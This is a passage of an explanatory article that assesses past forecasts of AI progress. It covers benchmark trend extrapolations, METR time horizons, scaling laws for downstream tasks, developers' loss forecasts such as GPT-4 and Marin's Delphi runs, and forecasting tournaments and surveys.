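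Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too conservative because it left out the new practice of letting models reason for longer before they answer. Later models did reason for longer, but the best score, 80.9%, was still below the forecast. Flawed tasks in the benchmark may explain the miss, since they may have capped scores at about 84%. But memorised solutions could also have raised the best score. It is therefore hard to tell whether the forecasters overestimated the models' ability or how high a score the benchmark allowed.

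The other forecasts are harder to judge because they lack a resolution rule. The 54% forecast is for a harness with three tools and limits of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Judging it fairly would require running that harness on the best models of January 2026, since a leaderboard score from a better harness could be nearly 30 points higher. The RE-Bench forecast of 0.73 relied on data from METR, which had not put much effort into tuning, so comparing it with a best-of-128 score, like the record from the end of 2024, would test a different prediction.

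The paper's abstract and results give 54% and 87% for SWE-bench Verified, but its list of contributions gives 55% and 85%, so the exact figures are slightly uncertain. The difference could decide a bet, but it hardly matters here.

Their forecasts of dates had very wide intervals. They expected the best systems to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Their best guess for when systems would reach a human expert's score on RE-Bench was December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval of nearly eight years is probably justified with only a handful of data points, but very few outcomes would count against it.

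### Two trends through the same record

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, shows how two trends can agree about the past and disagree about the future. METR published a trend in which the horizon doubled every 207 days, based on models going back to 2019. A line through only the models released since 2024 was steeper, with a doubling time of about four months. If the horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every T days, then after t days it will be

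h = h₀ · 2^(t/T)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes when Anthropic released it in February 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about 346 days later.

| Trend | After three months | At the release of Opus 4.6 | After two such periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling every 207 days | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours | 10 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 1.7 hours | 7.1 hours | 51 hours |

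In March 2026, METR put the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. This is nearly four times the slow trend's prediction and 1.7 times the fast trend's. An increase from 60 minutes to 12 hours in 346 days implies a doubling time of about 97 days.

After three months, the two trends differed by about 20 minutes, a gap far too small to detect with METR's measurements. The gap was large enough to matter only after a year. In early 2025, forecasters could defend using either record, since the long one had more data and the recent one had more relevant data. No goodness-of-fit statistic could have shown which pace would continue.

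Some of the gap could reflect changes in measurement, because the 207-day trend came from older tasks and an older statistical method. METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026 and corrected the method in March. The March correction can't explain the gap, though, because it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which brought the measured value closer to the slow trend.

METR's estimates are also very uncertain for tasks this long. For GPT-5.6 Sol, with a similar estimate of 11.3 hours, the 95% interval ran from 5 to 40 hours. If the interval for Opus 4.6 is about as wide in proportion, it includes the fast trend's 7.1 hours but not the slow trend's 3.2, so the result is much stronger evidence against the slow trend than against the fast one. Neither trend came with a registered forecast for this model, and anyone making the comparison now chooses the start and end points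 after seeing the results. Opus 4.6 might also lie above a trend that later models will return to.

### Why single tasks go wrong

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict partly because a scaling law predicts the probability that a model gives to the right answer, while the score depends on whether that probability is higher than those of a few specific wrong answers. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) follows the calculation one stage at a time to find where it stops being predictable.

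The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write. Exponentiating this gives the probability, and dividing that by the total probability of the listed answers gives the right answer's share of that total. The model gets a mark if the right answer has the largest share.

In an invented example, a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2%, and the three wrong answers 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%. The right answer has half of the total, so the model gets the question right. A larger model gives the right answer 4%, but it gives one wrong answer 6% and the other two 1% each. The probability of the right answer has doubled, as a scaling law might predict, but its share of the total has fallen to a third, and the larger model gets the question wrong.

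Schaeffer and colleagues measured how often this matters across five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between models' training compute and their results at each stage of scoring. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was the logarithm of the right answer's probability. Only about 40% did when the result was the right answer's share of the total probability of the listed answers. Converting these shares into marks weakened the correlations further.

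Replacing accuracy with a smoother measure, such as the Brier score, didn't restore the lost correlations, because the Brier score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues think it would be better to predict how those probabilities change with scale too. This might be feasible, because they found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to move together.

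These correlations are for single questions, but a benchmark score averages over hundreds. If wrong answers gain and lose probability independently on different questions, most of the effect on the score cancels out. These changes in probability explain why converting loss to accuracy discards information, but the correlations don't show how far a forecast of the whole score will miss. A developer forecasting its own model's accuracy has to make the same conversion, no matter how well it can predict the loss.

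Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined whole tasks from an earlier study, which had proposed that task performance follows a straight line when plotted against a suitable transformation of the loss. Only 18 of the study's 46 tasks (39%) followed such a line closely. On the other 28, performance fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated at random or showed no trend.

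This figure uses a different standard from Owen's finding that more than half of tasks were predictable to within 10%, so it doesn't necessarily show worse predictability. Lourie and colleagues tested whether a task followed a straight line after transformation, while Owen measured his error when extrapolating an S-shaped curve. A noisy task could fail the first test and still produce a small error in the second.

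Lourie and colleagues disagree more directly with *Observational Scaling Laws* about sudden jumps. They treat a jump as a break that a forecaster can't extrapolate across using models from below it. *Observational Scaling Laws* argues that many jumps are smooth but steep curves that look broken because researchers tested only about five models over a huge range of compute. With dozens of models, the start of the rise becomes visible, and the results for the four emergent tasks support this. But a forecaster still needs some models whose scores have started to rise, as Owen also found, so testing more models won't help on a task where every existing model scores zero.

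Lourie and colleagues also found that trends can depend on details that seem harmless. To compare models trained on different data, researchers have to measure their loss on a common set of text. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, models trained on two collections of web text followed the same curve when the common text came from the web. When the common text was program code, one collection looked better. On CoQA, a question-answering test, changing the common text reversed which collection looked better.

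Ten tasks also appeared in a newer study with similar training data. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, followed a clean trend there but rose and fell in the original study, which used fewer answer choices. This difference is consistent with what Schaeffer and colleagues found about wrong answers, since removing some of them can change the curve. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in the newer study only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

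The 39% comes from one study's models and tasks, so it isn't a general success rate for scaling laws. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may fix some of these failures. Their examples show that a forecaster can't take a curve from someone else's experiment and assume it will still hold if the answer choices or the text used to measure loss change.

### Predicting a score from a description

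All these methods need earlier scores on the same benchmark or similar ones. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model could predict a score from a written description of the test. Their dataset, EvalCast (formerly Precog), contains 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each description covers the task, data, metric and prompting method, but leaves out the dataset's name and all numerical results.

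GPT-5 was the best predictor. On a 0-to-100 scale, its average error was 14.7 points for results from 2023 and 2024, and 14.8 for results from 2025, after its training data ended. Guessing the average of all the 2025 results every time would have given an average error of 23.0 points. GPT-5's error was about a third smaller, even though a real forecaster wouldn't know that average in advance.

The similar errors in the two periods suggest that GPT-5 wasn't just reproducing published results. About two-thirds of the 2025 results used older datasets, for which it might have had access to other scores, but its average error on entirely new datasets was only slightly higher, at 15.1 points.

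In one trial, seven doctoral students each made 20 predictions from the same kind of descriptions. Their average error was 19.6 points, only slightly better than the 21.7 from guessing the average. GPT-5 did better on the same questions. The trial shows that the task is hard, but it is too small to show much about human experts.

An error of 15 points is too large for most benchmark forecasts, but the predictions are more useful for choosing between tests. When Park and colleagues compared parts of the same benchmark under identical conditions, GPT-5 predicted which part would get the higher score much more often than chance, particularly when the scores were far apart. Someone designing a benchmark could use these predictions to drop parts that are likely to be too easy.

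EvalCast doesn't test predictions about future models. GPT-5 had to estimate how hard a new test would be for GPT-4 or GPT-4o, both older models it was familiar with. Forecasting next year's best score requires estimating how much models will improve, and the descriptions contain no information about that.

Other researchers give the predictor more information. *TasteVal* (2026) asks models to predict the results of 1,173 machine-learning experiments after showing them earlier experiments in the same series and their scores. It notes that no predictor could be perfect, because correct implementations of the same description can differ subtly and produce different results. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) goes further by including part of the training record itself. In one example, Claude Opus 5 had to predict the rest of a Marin training run from the first 20%, and it called its uncertainty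 "moderate" because it was extrapolating the shape of the remaining curve.

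## How accurate were developers who forecast their own training runs?

Developers can avoid many of these problems when they forecast their own models, because they can keep everything but scale the same. Their published errors for predictions of loss have been 1% or less. Their predictions of benchmark scores have been much less consistent, with errors from 0.3 to 11 percentage points.

### GPT-4

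OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results partly to check its own engineering. Tuning such a large run by trial and error was too expensive, so OpenAI used small runs to estimate what the large one should achieve.

The loss forecast was for text from OpenAI's internal codebase, which the company had kept out of the training data. OpenAI published the comparison as a plot, without giving numbers for the forecast, the result or the error. The vertical axis runs from 1 to 6 bits per word, so a reader could easily overlook a miss of 0.03 bits, even though it would be 2% of a loss of 1.5.

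For HumanEval, OpenAI extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, using the formula

−(average of log pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

Here α and k are positive constants, and a problem's pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed. If a model never solves a problem, the logarithm of its pass rate is infinite, so the formula works only for problems that every model solves at least once. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them.

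OpenAI's registered predictions used only information from before training began. The company plotted the result for the third-easiest group of problems, which had 23 problems, and the prediction matched it very closely. It reported that predictions for four of the other five groups were almost as accurate, but that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. It did not say how much worse. OpenAI presumably chose which group to plot after seeing all six results, so the plot may make the method look slightly more accurate than it was.

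The registered quantity also differs from the score most people quote, GPT-4's 67.0% pass rate on HumanEval. That score includes the hardest problems, and OpenAI published no forecast of it. Nobody can calculate it from the average logarithm. For example, two problems with pass rates of 90% and 10% have the same average as two problems with pass rates of 50% each, but the formula's left-hand side is 1.20 for the first pair and 0.69 for the second.

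HumanEval is public, so anyone with access to GPT-4 could run it. But checking the forecast also requires the dated prediction, the list of problems in each group and the smaller models' pass rates. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, data and training method, and both plots set GPT-4's compute to 1, so they show only relative compute. The forecasts were therefore much better evidence for people inside OpenAI than for anyone else.

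### Delphi's fixed recipe

Marin published nearly everything OpenAI had kept private. Its Delphi suite consists of 88 training runs that follow one recipe. All the models use the design of Alibaba's Qwen 3 models and were trained on the same mixture of web text, code and mathematics.

The recipe converts a compute budget into a complete set of training settings, so the team has little left to adjust by hand when the large run begins. To set the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, Marin multiplies a reference value by (T₀/T)^0.3, among other adjustments. T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. This factor is 0.74 for a model trained on 7 billion tokens and 0.19 for the largest model, trained on 628 billion. Marin also chose an optimiser (the procedure that updates the model's parameters) that removes the need for another setting, weight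 decay.

Marin fitted its scaling law to 81 small runs at seven compute budgets, from about 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, with models of several sizes at each budget. Training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so doubling a model's parameters halves the tokens it can train on within the same budget. Very small models learn too little from each token and very large ones train on too little text, so the loss is lowest at a size in between. Comparing the lowest loss at each budget shows how loss falls with compute when model size is well chosen.

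Marin tested the extrapolation with seven larger runs: three at 10²¹ FLOP and three at 10²², with different random seeds, and one at 10²³ for a model with 25 billion parameters. That last run used about 300 times as much compute as the largest of the 81 small runs in the fit. Marin reports that its registered forecast of the 25-billion-parameter model's final loss was within 0.2% of the actual value.

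Marin's success is meaningful because its forecast was hard to get right. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several methods using the same 81 small runs, and measured their errors in predicting the seven larger runs' loss on Paloma, a collection of texts from many sources. Marin's earlier forecast had an average error of 0.0182 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. The standard formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which predicts loss from parameters and tokens, had an average error of 0.149 nats. That is about eight times as large, so anybody who had registered the formula's prediction would have missed badly.

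The 0.2% error on the largest run also seems to have been one of Marin's better results. Its average error across the test runs was 0.0182 nats, which is 0.6% to 0.9% of a loss between 2 and 3 nats. If both figures use the same measure of loss, Marin must have missed some of the smaller runs by more than it missed the largest. *Meta Models* had a lower average error, 0.0093, using a machine-learning method that corrects the Chinchilla formula. But it missed the largest run by 0.032 nats, several times Marin's reported error, even though its results came after that run was complete.

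### From probabilities to test scores

Marin also used Delphi to forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) with its two-stage method. The first stage extrapolates a "soft metric", a smooth measure of how much probability the model gives to the right answer.

On MMLU, the soft metric is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the answer choices. HumanEval and GSM8K have no choices, so Marin takes a correct written answer and measures the model's loss on it in bits per byte:

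bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the answer) / (length of the answer in bytes)

A model that scores 0.5 bits per byte on a 100-byte reference program gives that exact program a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The model can still solve the problem, because many other programs also work. If the score falls to 0.4, the reference program becomes about a thousand times as likely, and the model probably gets better at writing the other programs too.

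Marin converts the soft metric into a score using an S-shaped curve fitted to other models, including Qwen 3, Llama 2 and 3, OLMo 2 and its own earlier Marin 8B, which are strong enough to show where scores rise. The conversion assumes that a Delphi model with the same bits per byte as a Llama model will get the same score. That assumption could fail if, for example, the Llama model had been trained on many more questions in the benchmark's format.

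Marin calls only the loss forecast "pre-registered". It says "the same process" produces forecasts for the three benchmarks, but it doesn't claim that these were registered in advance and gives no error for them. Without a dated record, the benchmark forecasts deserve no more credit than a backtest, and the loss forecast's 0.2% error doesn't apply to them.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) later tested the two-step method on Delphi by hiding some of the larger models. The S-shaped curve fitted well, but when enough models were hidden, the law connecting compute to bits per byte became inaccurate, and so did the predicted scores. This is a little surprising, because people usually expect the S-shaped curve to be the source of error.

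### The Allen Institute's model ladders

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, had tried a similar method two years earlier and published the errors for each task. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues trained 16 small models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of data for each size. They used this "ladder" to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two targets. The larger target used about 200 times the compute of the largest ladder model.

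Unlike Marin, they fitted the S-shaped curve to their own small models, using about 1,400 checkpoints saved during training, so they didn't have to assume that other developers' models behave the same way. But this works only if small models already score above chance, so they marked multiple-choice questions in a way that is easier for the models. The tester measures bits per byte for the text of each answer and counts the answer with the lowest value as the model's choice, so the model doesn't have to name the letter of the right answer.

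| Task | 7B predicted | 7B actual | 13B predicted | 13B actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 48.4% | 49.0% | 51.3% | 51.6% |
| HellaSwag | 82.5% | 81.3% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.2% | 82.0% | 82.1% | 83.0% |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 58.7% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 61.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7% | 72.6% | 77.6% | 74.1% |
| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 44.2% | 49.4% | 44.9% | 48.6% |
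| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 76.6% | 84.6% | 77.2% | 87.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5% | 61.9% | 52.7% | 63.8% |

The predictions for the first four tasks were within about two points, and those for MMLU were excellent. The ARC-Challenge predictions were off by 10 and 11 points. Bhagia and colleagues had already left out two tasks, BoolQ and Winogrande, because the ladder models' scores did not rise steadily with scale. That rule is reasonable, and a forecaster could apply it before seeing the targets, but it limits the table to tasks that had looked predictable.

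These were backtests. The researchers derived the ladder's training settings from those of the 7-billion-parameter target, whose main training run had stopped a little short of its planned length. They trained the target on another 50 billion tokens to make it comparable with the ladder. They also tried other versions of the method, such as using general loss as the intermediate step, and preferred theirs because it worked better on the tasks they cared about most, including MMLU. That choice partly explains the excellent MMLU prediction. Developers can still use the ladder for real forecasts, since they can run it before the target, but they should expect somewhat larger errors on new models.

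The good result on Social IQa involved some luck, because two errors largely cancelled. The first step predicted too high a loss, which lowered the predicted score. The second step would have overestimated the score by 4.7% of its value if given the true loss of the 7-billion-parameter model. Together, the two steps missed by only 2.0%. On ARC-Challenge, both steps pushed the prediction down, which is why it missed by so much.

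### How a tiny error in loss becomes a large error in a score

A forecast of total loss can be nearly perfect while the forecast for one skill is far off. Suppose mathematics makes up 1% of the test text, and the model has the same average loss on mathematics as on everything else. If the forecaster gets the loss on mathematics wrong by 20% and the rest exactly right, the total is wrong by only 0.2%, even though GSM8K scores depend mostly on the mathematics portion.

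The S-shaped curve then magnifies the error in the task's own loss. In an invented multiple-choice test, accuracy rises from 25% to 100% as loss falls, following

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(10(L − 1)))

The model scores 62.5% at a loss of 1.0. A forecaster who predicts a loss of 1.05 would predict a score of about 53%, which is 9 points too low. An error of 0.2% in L would change the predicted score by less than half a point. The danger is therefore in assuming that a forecast will be as accurate for a task whose loss is much less certain as it is for total loss.

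The ladder shows that such errors are common. Bhagia and colleagues fitted the task losses of their small models with average errors between 0.2% and 1.2%, depending on the task, but their forecasts of task loss for the two target models had average errors of 5.2% and 6.6%. Even when they used the targets' true task losses, the second step, predicting scores from task losses, had average errors of about 3.5% of the score.

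Small tests also add noise. HumanEval has 164 problems, so even a forecast that exactly matched a model's average chance of success could easily miss its score on a single run by 4 points.

### When a run beats its forecast

In May 2026, Liang reported in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that Marin had preregistered a loss of 2.252 for a different kind of model, a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The model has 129 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token, and it trained on a trillion tokens.

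Backlist, a website that carried Liang's post, reported that the result beat the forecast. Hall (2026), one of Marin's founders, writes in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the result was within 1% of the registered loss, which allows a miss in either direction. He doesn't give the final loss. If both accounts are right, the final loss was between about 2.23 and 2.25.

A lower loss than predicted is good for anyone who wants to use the model, but it is still a forecasting error. The evidence for a scaling law depends on how close the result is to the prediction, so a loss 1% below the prediction is as large an error as a loss 1% above it. If developers only had to beat their forecasts, they could add 3% to every prediction and succeed nearly every time, even with a poor scaling law.

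A 1% error in predicted loss can be small or large, depending on the comparison. On the curve that Liu and Gore fitted to the Farseer models, the loss at 10²³ FLOP would be about 1.75. A forecaster who expected no improvement after 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP would miss by 22%, so 1% is small by comparison. But only 0.23 of the 1.75 is reducible, and lowering the total by 1% would take about 60% more compute, while lowering it by 0.2% would take about 10% more. A scaling law with a 1% error could therefore still mislead a developer choosing between two designs.

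Random variation could also explain a narrow win. Runs with different seeds end with slightly different losses, and Delphi's repeated runs at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP give some idea of how much they vary. A forecast with an interval would let readers judge whether the mixture-of-experts result was unusual, but from a single number they can't tell whether the scaling law was slightly wrong or the run was slightly lucky.

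Marin's forecast for its largest run raises a different problem, because the team planned to keep improving the model during the run. In August 2026 the team began training a mixture of experts with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them in use at a time, on 18 trillion tokens. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a public forecast of the model's Paloma result, based on runs 300 times smaller. Open Athena, the non-profit that employs Marin's engineers, called the forecast "a lower bound on performance" because of the planned improvements.

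Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that the run finished on 5 November, after changes that included an update to the data mixture. Suppose the original forecast was 1% too optimistic and the changes lowered the loss by 2%. The model would then beat its forecast by about 1%, hiding the scaling law's error. A result worse than the forecast would still count against Marin, but a better one would be little evidence of the law's accuracy. The team could avoid this problem by registering a new forecast with each change and keeping the old ones on record.

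### Marin's public records

Marin keeps these records in its public GitHub repository. Issue 4697 covers the 129-billion-parameter run. Issue 8435 covers the 535-billion-parameter run and includes the design, the data and the predicted loss. Hall also links to live charts of the larger run's training. GitHub automatically dates each comment and marks edited ones, but a project's managers can delete comments.

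Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists many smaller experiments, including ones with disappointing results, and links to their discussions and charts. For example, three tests of adding particular high-quality texts near the end of training all led to "no major improvement compared to control". The list helps readers judge how many ideas the team tried before it settled on a recipe, but it doesn't give a complete count, because people curate it by hand and some experiments have no stated conclusion.

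### What a fixed recipe proves

Delphi is strong evidence that loss falls predictably when a developer increases compute and changes everything else by a fixed rule. The later runs extend this to other designs. Dial reports that Snowball, a mixture of experts that uses 2 billion parameters at a time, also finished within 1% of its target. It trained on 10 trillion tokens, or about 5,000 for each parameter in use, compared with 25 for the largest Delphi model. One team made all these forecasts with much of the same software, so they are less independent than forecasts from three laboratories would be.

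Each design needed its own small runs, because even a law that was perfectly accurate for Delphi could fail for the same team's next model. Hall estimates that the 129-billion-parameter model's recipe was 6.7 times as efficient as Delphi's in theory, and 3.6 times on the chips the team used. If the theoretical figure is right, a law fitted to Delphi's recipe would have predicted a loss nearly 4% too high for the new model at the same compute, based on the Farseer curve.

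The team also prefers designs that it expects to be predictable. Dial says that registering a forecast "only means something" if Marin works on the forecast and launches a design it trusts to scale. Any large departure from earlier designs had to offer enough benefit to justify losing the evidence that those designs were stable. In the month before launch, the team found that raising one learning rate by 20% caused growing spikes in training, and that leaving out a small penalty made the loss blow up in long runs. It fixed both problems before the main run.

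The team trained an earlier model, Marin 32B, without this preparation. Hall recalls that they chose its settings hastily and then had to alter the model partway through training because the loss kept spiking. A curve fitted to healthy small runs would not have predicted those spikes. An accurate forecast therefore depends partly on good engineering, and Marin's record probably overstates how predictable a hurried or experimental run would be.

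The Delphi models also have had no post-training, unlike finished commercial models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* found that bits per byte followed scale much less cleanly in families of post-trained models than in Delphi. A company could forecast the loss of its next base model to within 0.2% and still be unsure how well the finished product will write software, because much of that ability may come from post-training, which the forecast doesn't cover.

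## How accurate were surveys and tournaments that forecast benchmark scores by a date?

Marin chose its models' design, data and compute before it predicted their loss. People who answer surveys or enter forecasting tournaments don't control any of these, and they usually have to predict the best score any developer will reach by a certain date. In 2021 and 2022, these forecasters badly underestimated language models. Those who answered a survey about 2025 did much better, but they also followed AI more closely than most of the earlier forecasters, which may fully explain the improvement.

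### Four questions on Hypermind

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor whose research group had built the MATH benchmark, posed questions about four benchmarks on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters had until the end of September to predict the best score on each benchmark on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU and two vision tests, Adversarial CIFAR-10 (small pictures altered to fool the model) and Something Something v2 (short videos of people handling objects).

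The forecasters predicted a score of 12.7% on MATH for 2022. The result was 50.3%, a level they had not expected until about 2025. On MMLU they expected a rise from 44% to 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far into the upper tail of the forecasters' combined distribution. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper report in Planned Obsolescence, a blog about advanced AI, that the forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would score above 20% on MATH. The vision forecasts were much closer. Scores were somewhat below the predicted 70.4% on the altered pictures and somewhat above the predicted 73.0% on the videos.

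The MATH result came from Google's Minerva model and appeared on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and a forecast of no change would have been more accurate. When one paper can produce several years' expected progress, a sensible forecast has much of its probability near the current score and a long tail above it.

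Hypermind's software capped the standard deviation of forecasts, which made wide ones hard to enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, estimated a 40% chance that his 90% interval for MMLU would have contained the result without the cap. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. The cap may therefore explain the miss on MMLU, but it probably doesn't explain much of the miss on MATH.

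Another forecast supports this. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and an interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. Using software without a cap, they gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would exceed 50.3%, the score Minerva reached four years early.

The forecasters could have looked at how fast scores on earlier benchmarks had risen. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release. But this is only one example, chosen after the MATH result was known.

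Machine-learning researchers would probably have done no better. Few of them had registered forecasts, but Steinhardt wrote in 2021 that Hypermind's MATH forecasts were for faster progress than he expected, and he believed most of his colleagues expected even slower progress than he did.

### Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023

In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for 30 June 2023. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts from the same day were similar and perhaps slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had another month, until mid-August, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. Their median in July had been 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing models could already score 74.2%.

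*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated and that Hypermind's forecasters underestimated progress the most. Very little evidence supports this ranking, because it uses only two benchmarks, and GPT-4 set the record on one while a fine-tuned version of GPT-4 set it on the other.

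Steinhardt's MATH forecast was slightly too high, but it would probably have been too low if the resolution rules had not excluded one of the record-setting team's results. That result came from another technique, which added about ten points but used data the rules disallowed.

Steinhardt had also published his reasoning, so he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had identified most of the ways models improved on MATH, but forgot that developers usually train larger models on more data. On MMLU, he correctly expected most of the gain to come from larger general-purpose models, but slightly underestimated how much they would help.

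Some people knew GPT-4's MMLU score many months before the public did. One of them, who entered both the Hypermind contest and a larger tournament in 2022, withdrew from the MMLU questions after learning the score. Such inside knowledge matters little for a crowd of outsiders, but it makes an individual's very accurate forecast hard to interpret unless the forecaster discloses what they knew.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

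The larger tournament was the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who summarised its AI forecasts with the institute, counts 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and could win prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

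Participants in the tournament forecast 2024 scores on MATH and MMLU. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH was 55%, barely above the 50.3% that Minerva had just reached. Some of them had probably not heard of Minerva yet. They raised their forecasts in later stages, and at least one participant cited Hypermind's miss as a warning against underestimating progress. The AI experts' final median was 80%, close to Steinhardt's prediction of 80.7% for 2024.

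The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* later reported the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The last row is about when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, as one did in July 2025.

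| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The first three rows probably give the chance of a score at least that high. If so, the experts did fairly well on those benchmarks, because a result with a 21% chance of being reached or beaten falls inside an ordinary 80% interval. The MATH and MMLU results fell just outside the superforecasters' 80% intervals. The Olympiad result badly surprised both groups.

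But across all 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which also covered climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse. Individual participants did not beat persistence or a formula that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat persistence, and none that it beat the trend formula.

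### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Binksmith and colleagues surveyed 421 people for AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, and recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter. Epoch AI found that 73% of them said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Few groups of economists or members of the public would give similar answers.

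The survey asked respondents to forecast the best score on each of five benchmarks by the end of 2025. OSWorld has simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, and Cybench has 40 hacking problems from professional competitions. The last column of the table shows how many of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the result.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Best reported score after o3 | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
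| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |

On average, the 80% intervals contained the result 81% of the time. This is encouraging, but five benchmarks in one year are too few to show that the forecasts were well calibrated.

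Several of the results are less certain than they look. The RE-Bench question covered the original seven tasks, but the score of 1.13 comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of them. If the model had averaged 0.8 on the other two, its score on all seven would have been about 1.04, and if it had averaged 1.5, about 1.24. Epoch AI also thinks other models released in late 2025 might have beaten Gemini 3 Pro if somebody had tested them.

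Epoch AI first published an OSWorld result of 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. The correction may also have changed how many intervals contained the result, and the 85.8% in the table probably predates it. The forecasters had also seen scores from a somewhat different test, because OSWorld's developers altered most of the tasks in July 2025 and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages.

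The least accurate forecasts were for Cybench. Some respondents relied on a general feeling that the benchmark was hard and did not extrapolate its scores. Many also thought that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, because signs of hacking ability would attract scrutiny. But Anthropic reported 82%, or 32 of 39 problems. The survey's rule specified all 40 problems, but Anthropic had rebuilt only 39. Including the missing problem would have made the score either 80% or 82.5%.

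The survey contributed to this miss. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, not knowing that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had expected the same 27-point gain from 45%, their median forecast would have been 72%, and their error would have been half as large.

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark where the median forecast was clearly too high. Respondents argued that developers worked hard to raise their scores on it, and that benchmark scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they start climbing. Epoch AI found these arguments sensible and was slightly puzzled that scores didn't get closer to 90%. It doubted that faulty problems had capped scores, since models had collectively solved 87% of the problems. OpenAI's audit in February 2026 found more faults than Epoch AI had assumed, which makes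 a cap more plausible.

### Rescoring the survey

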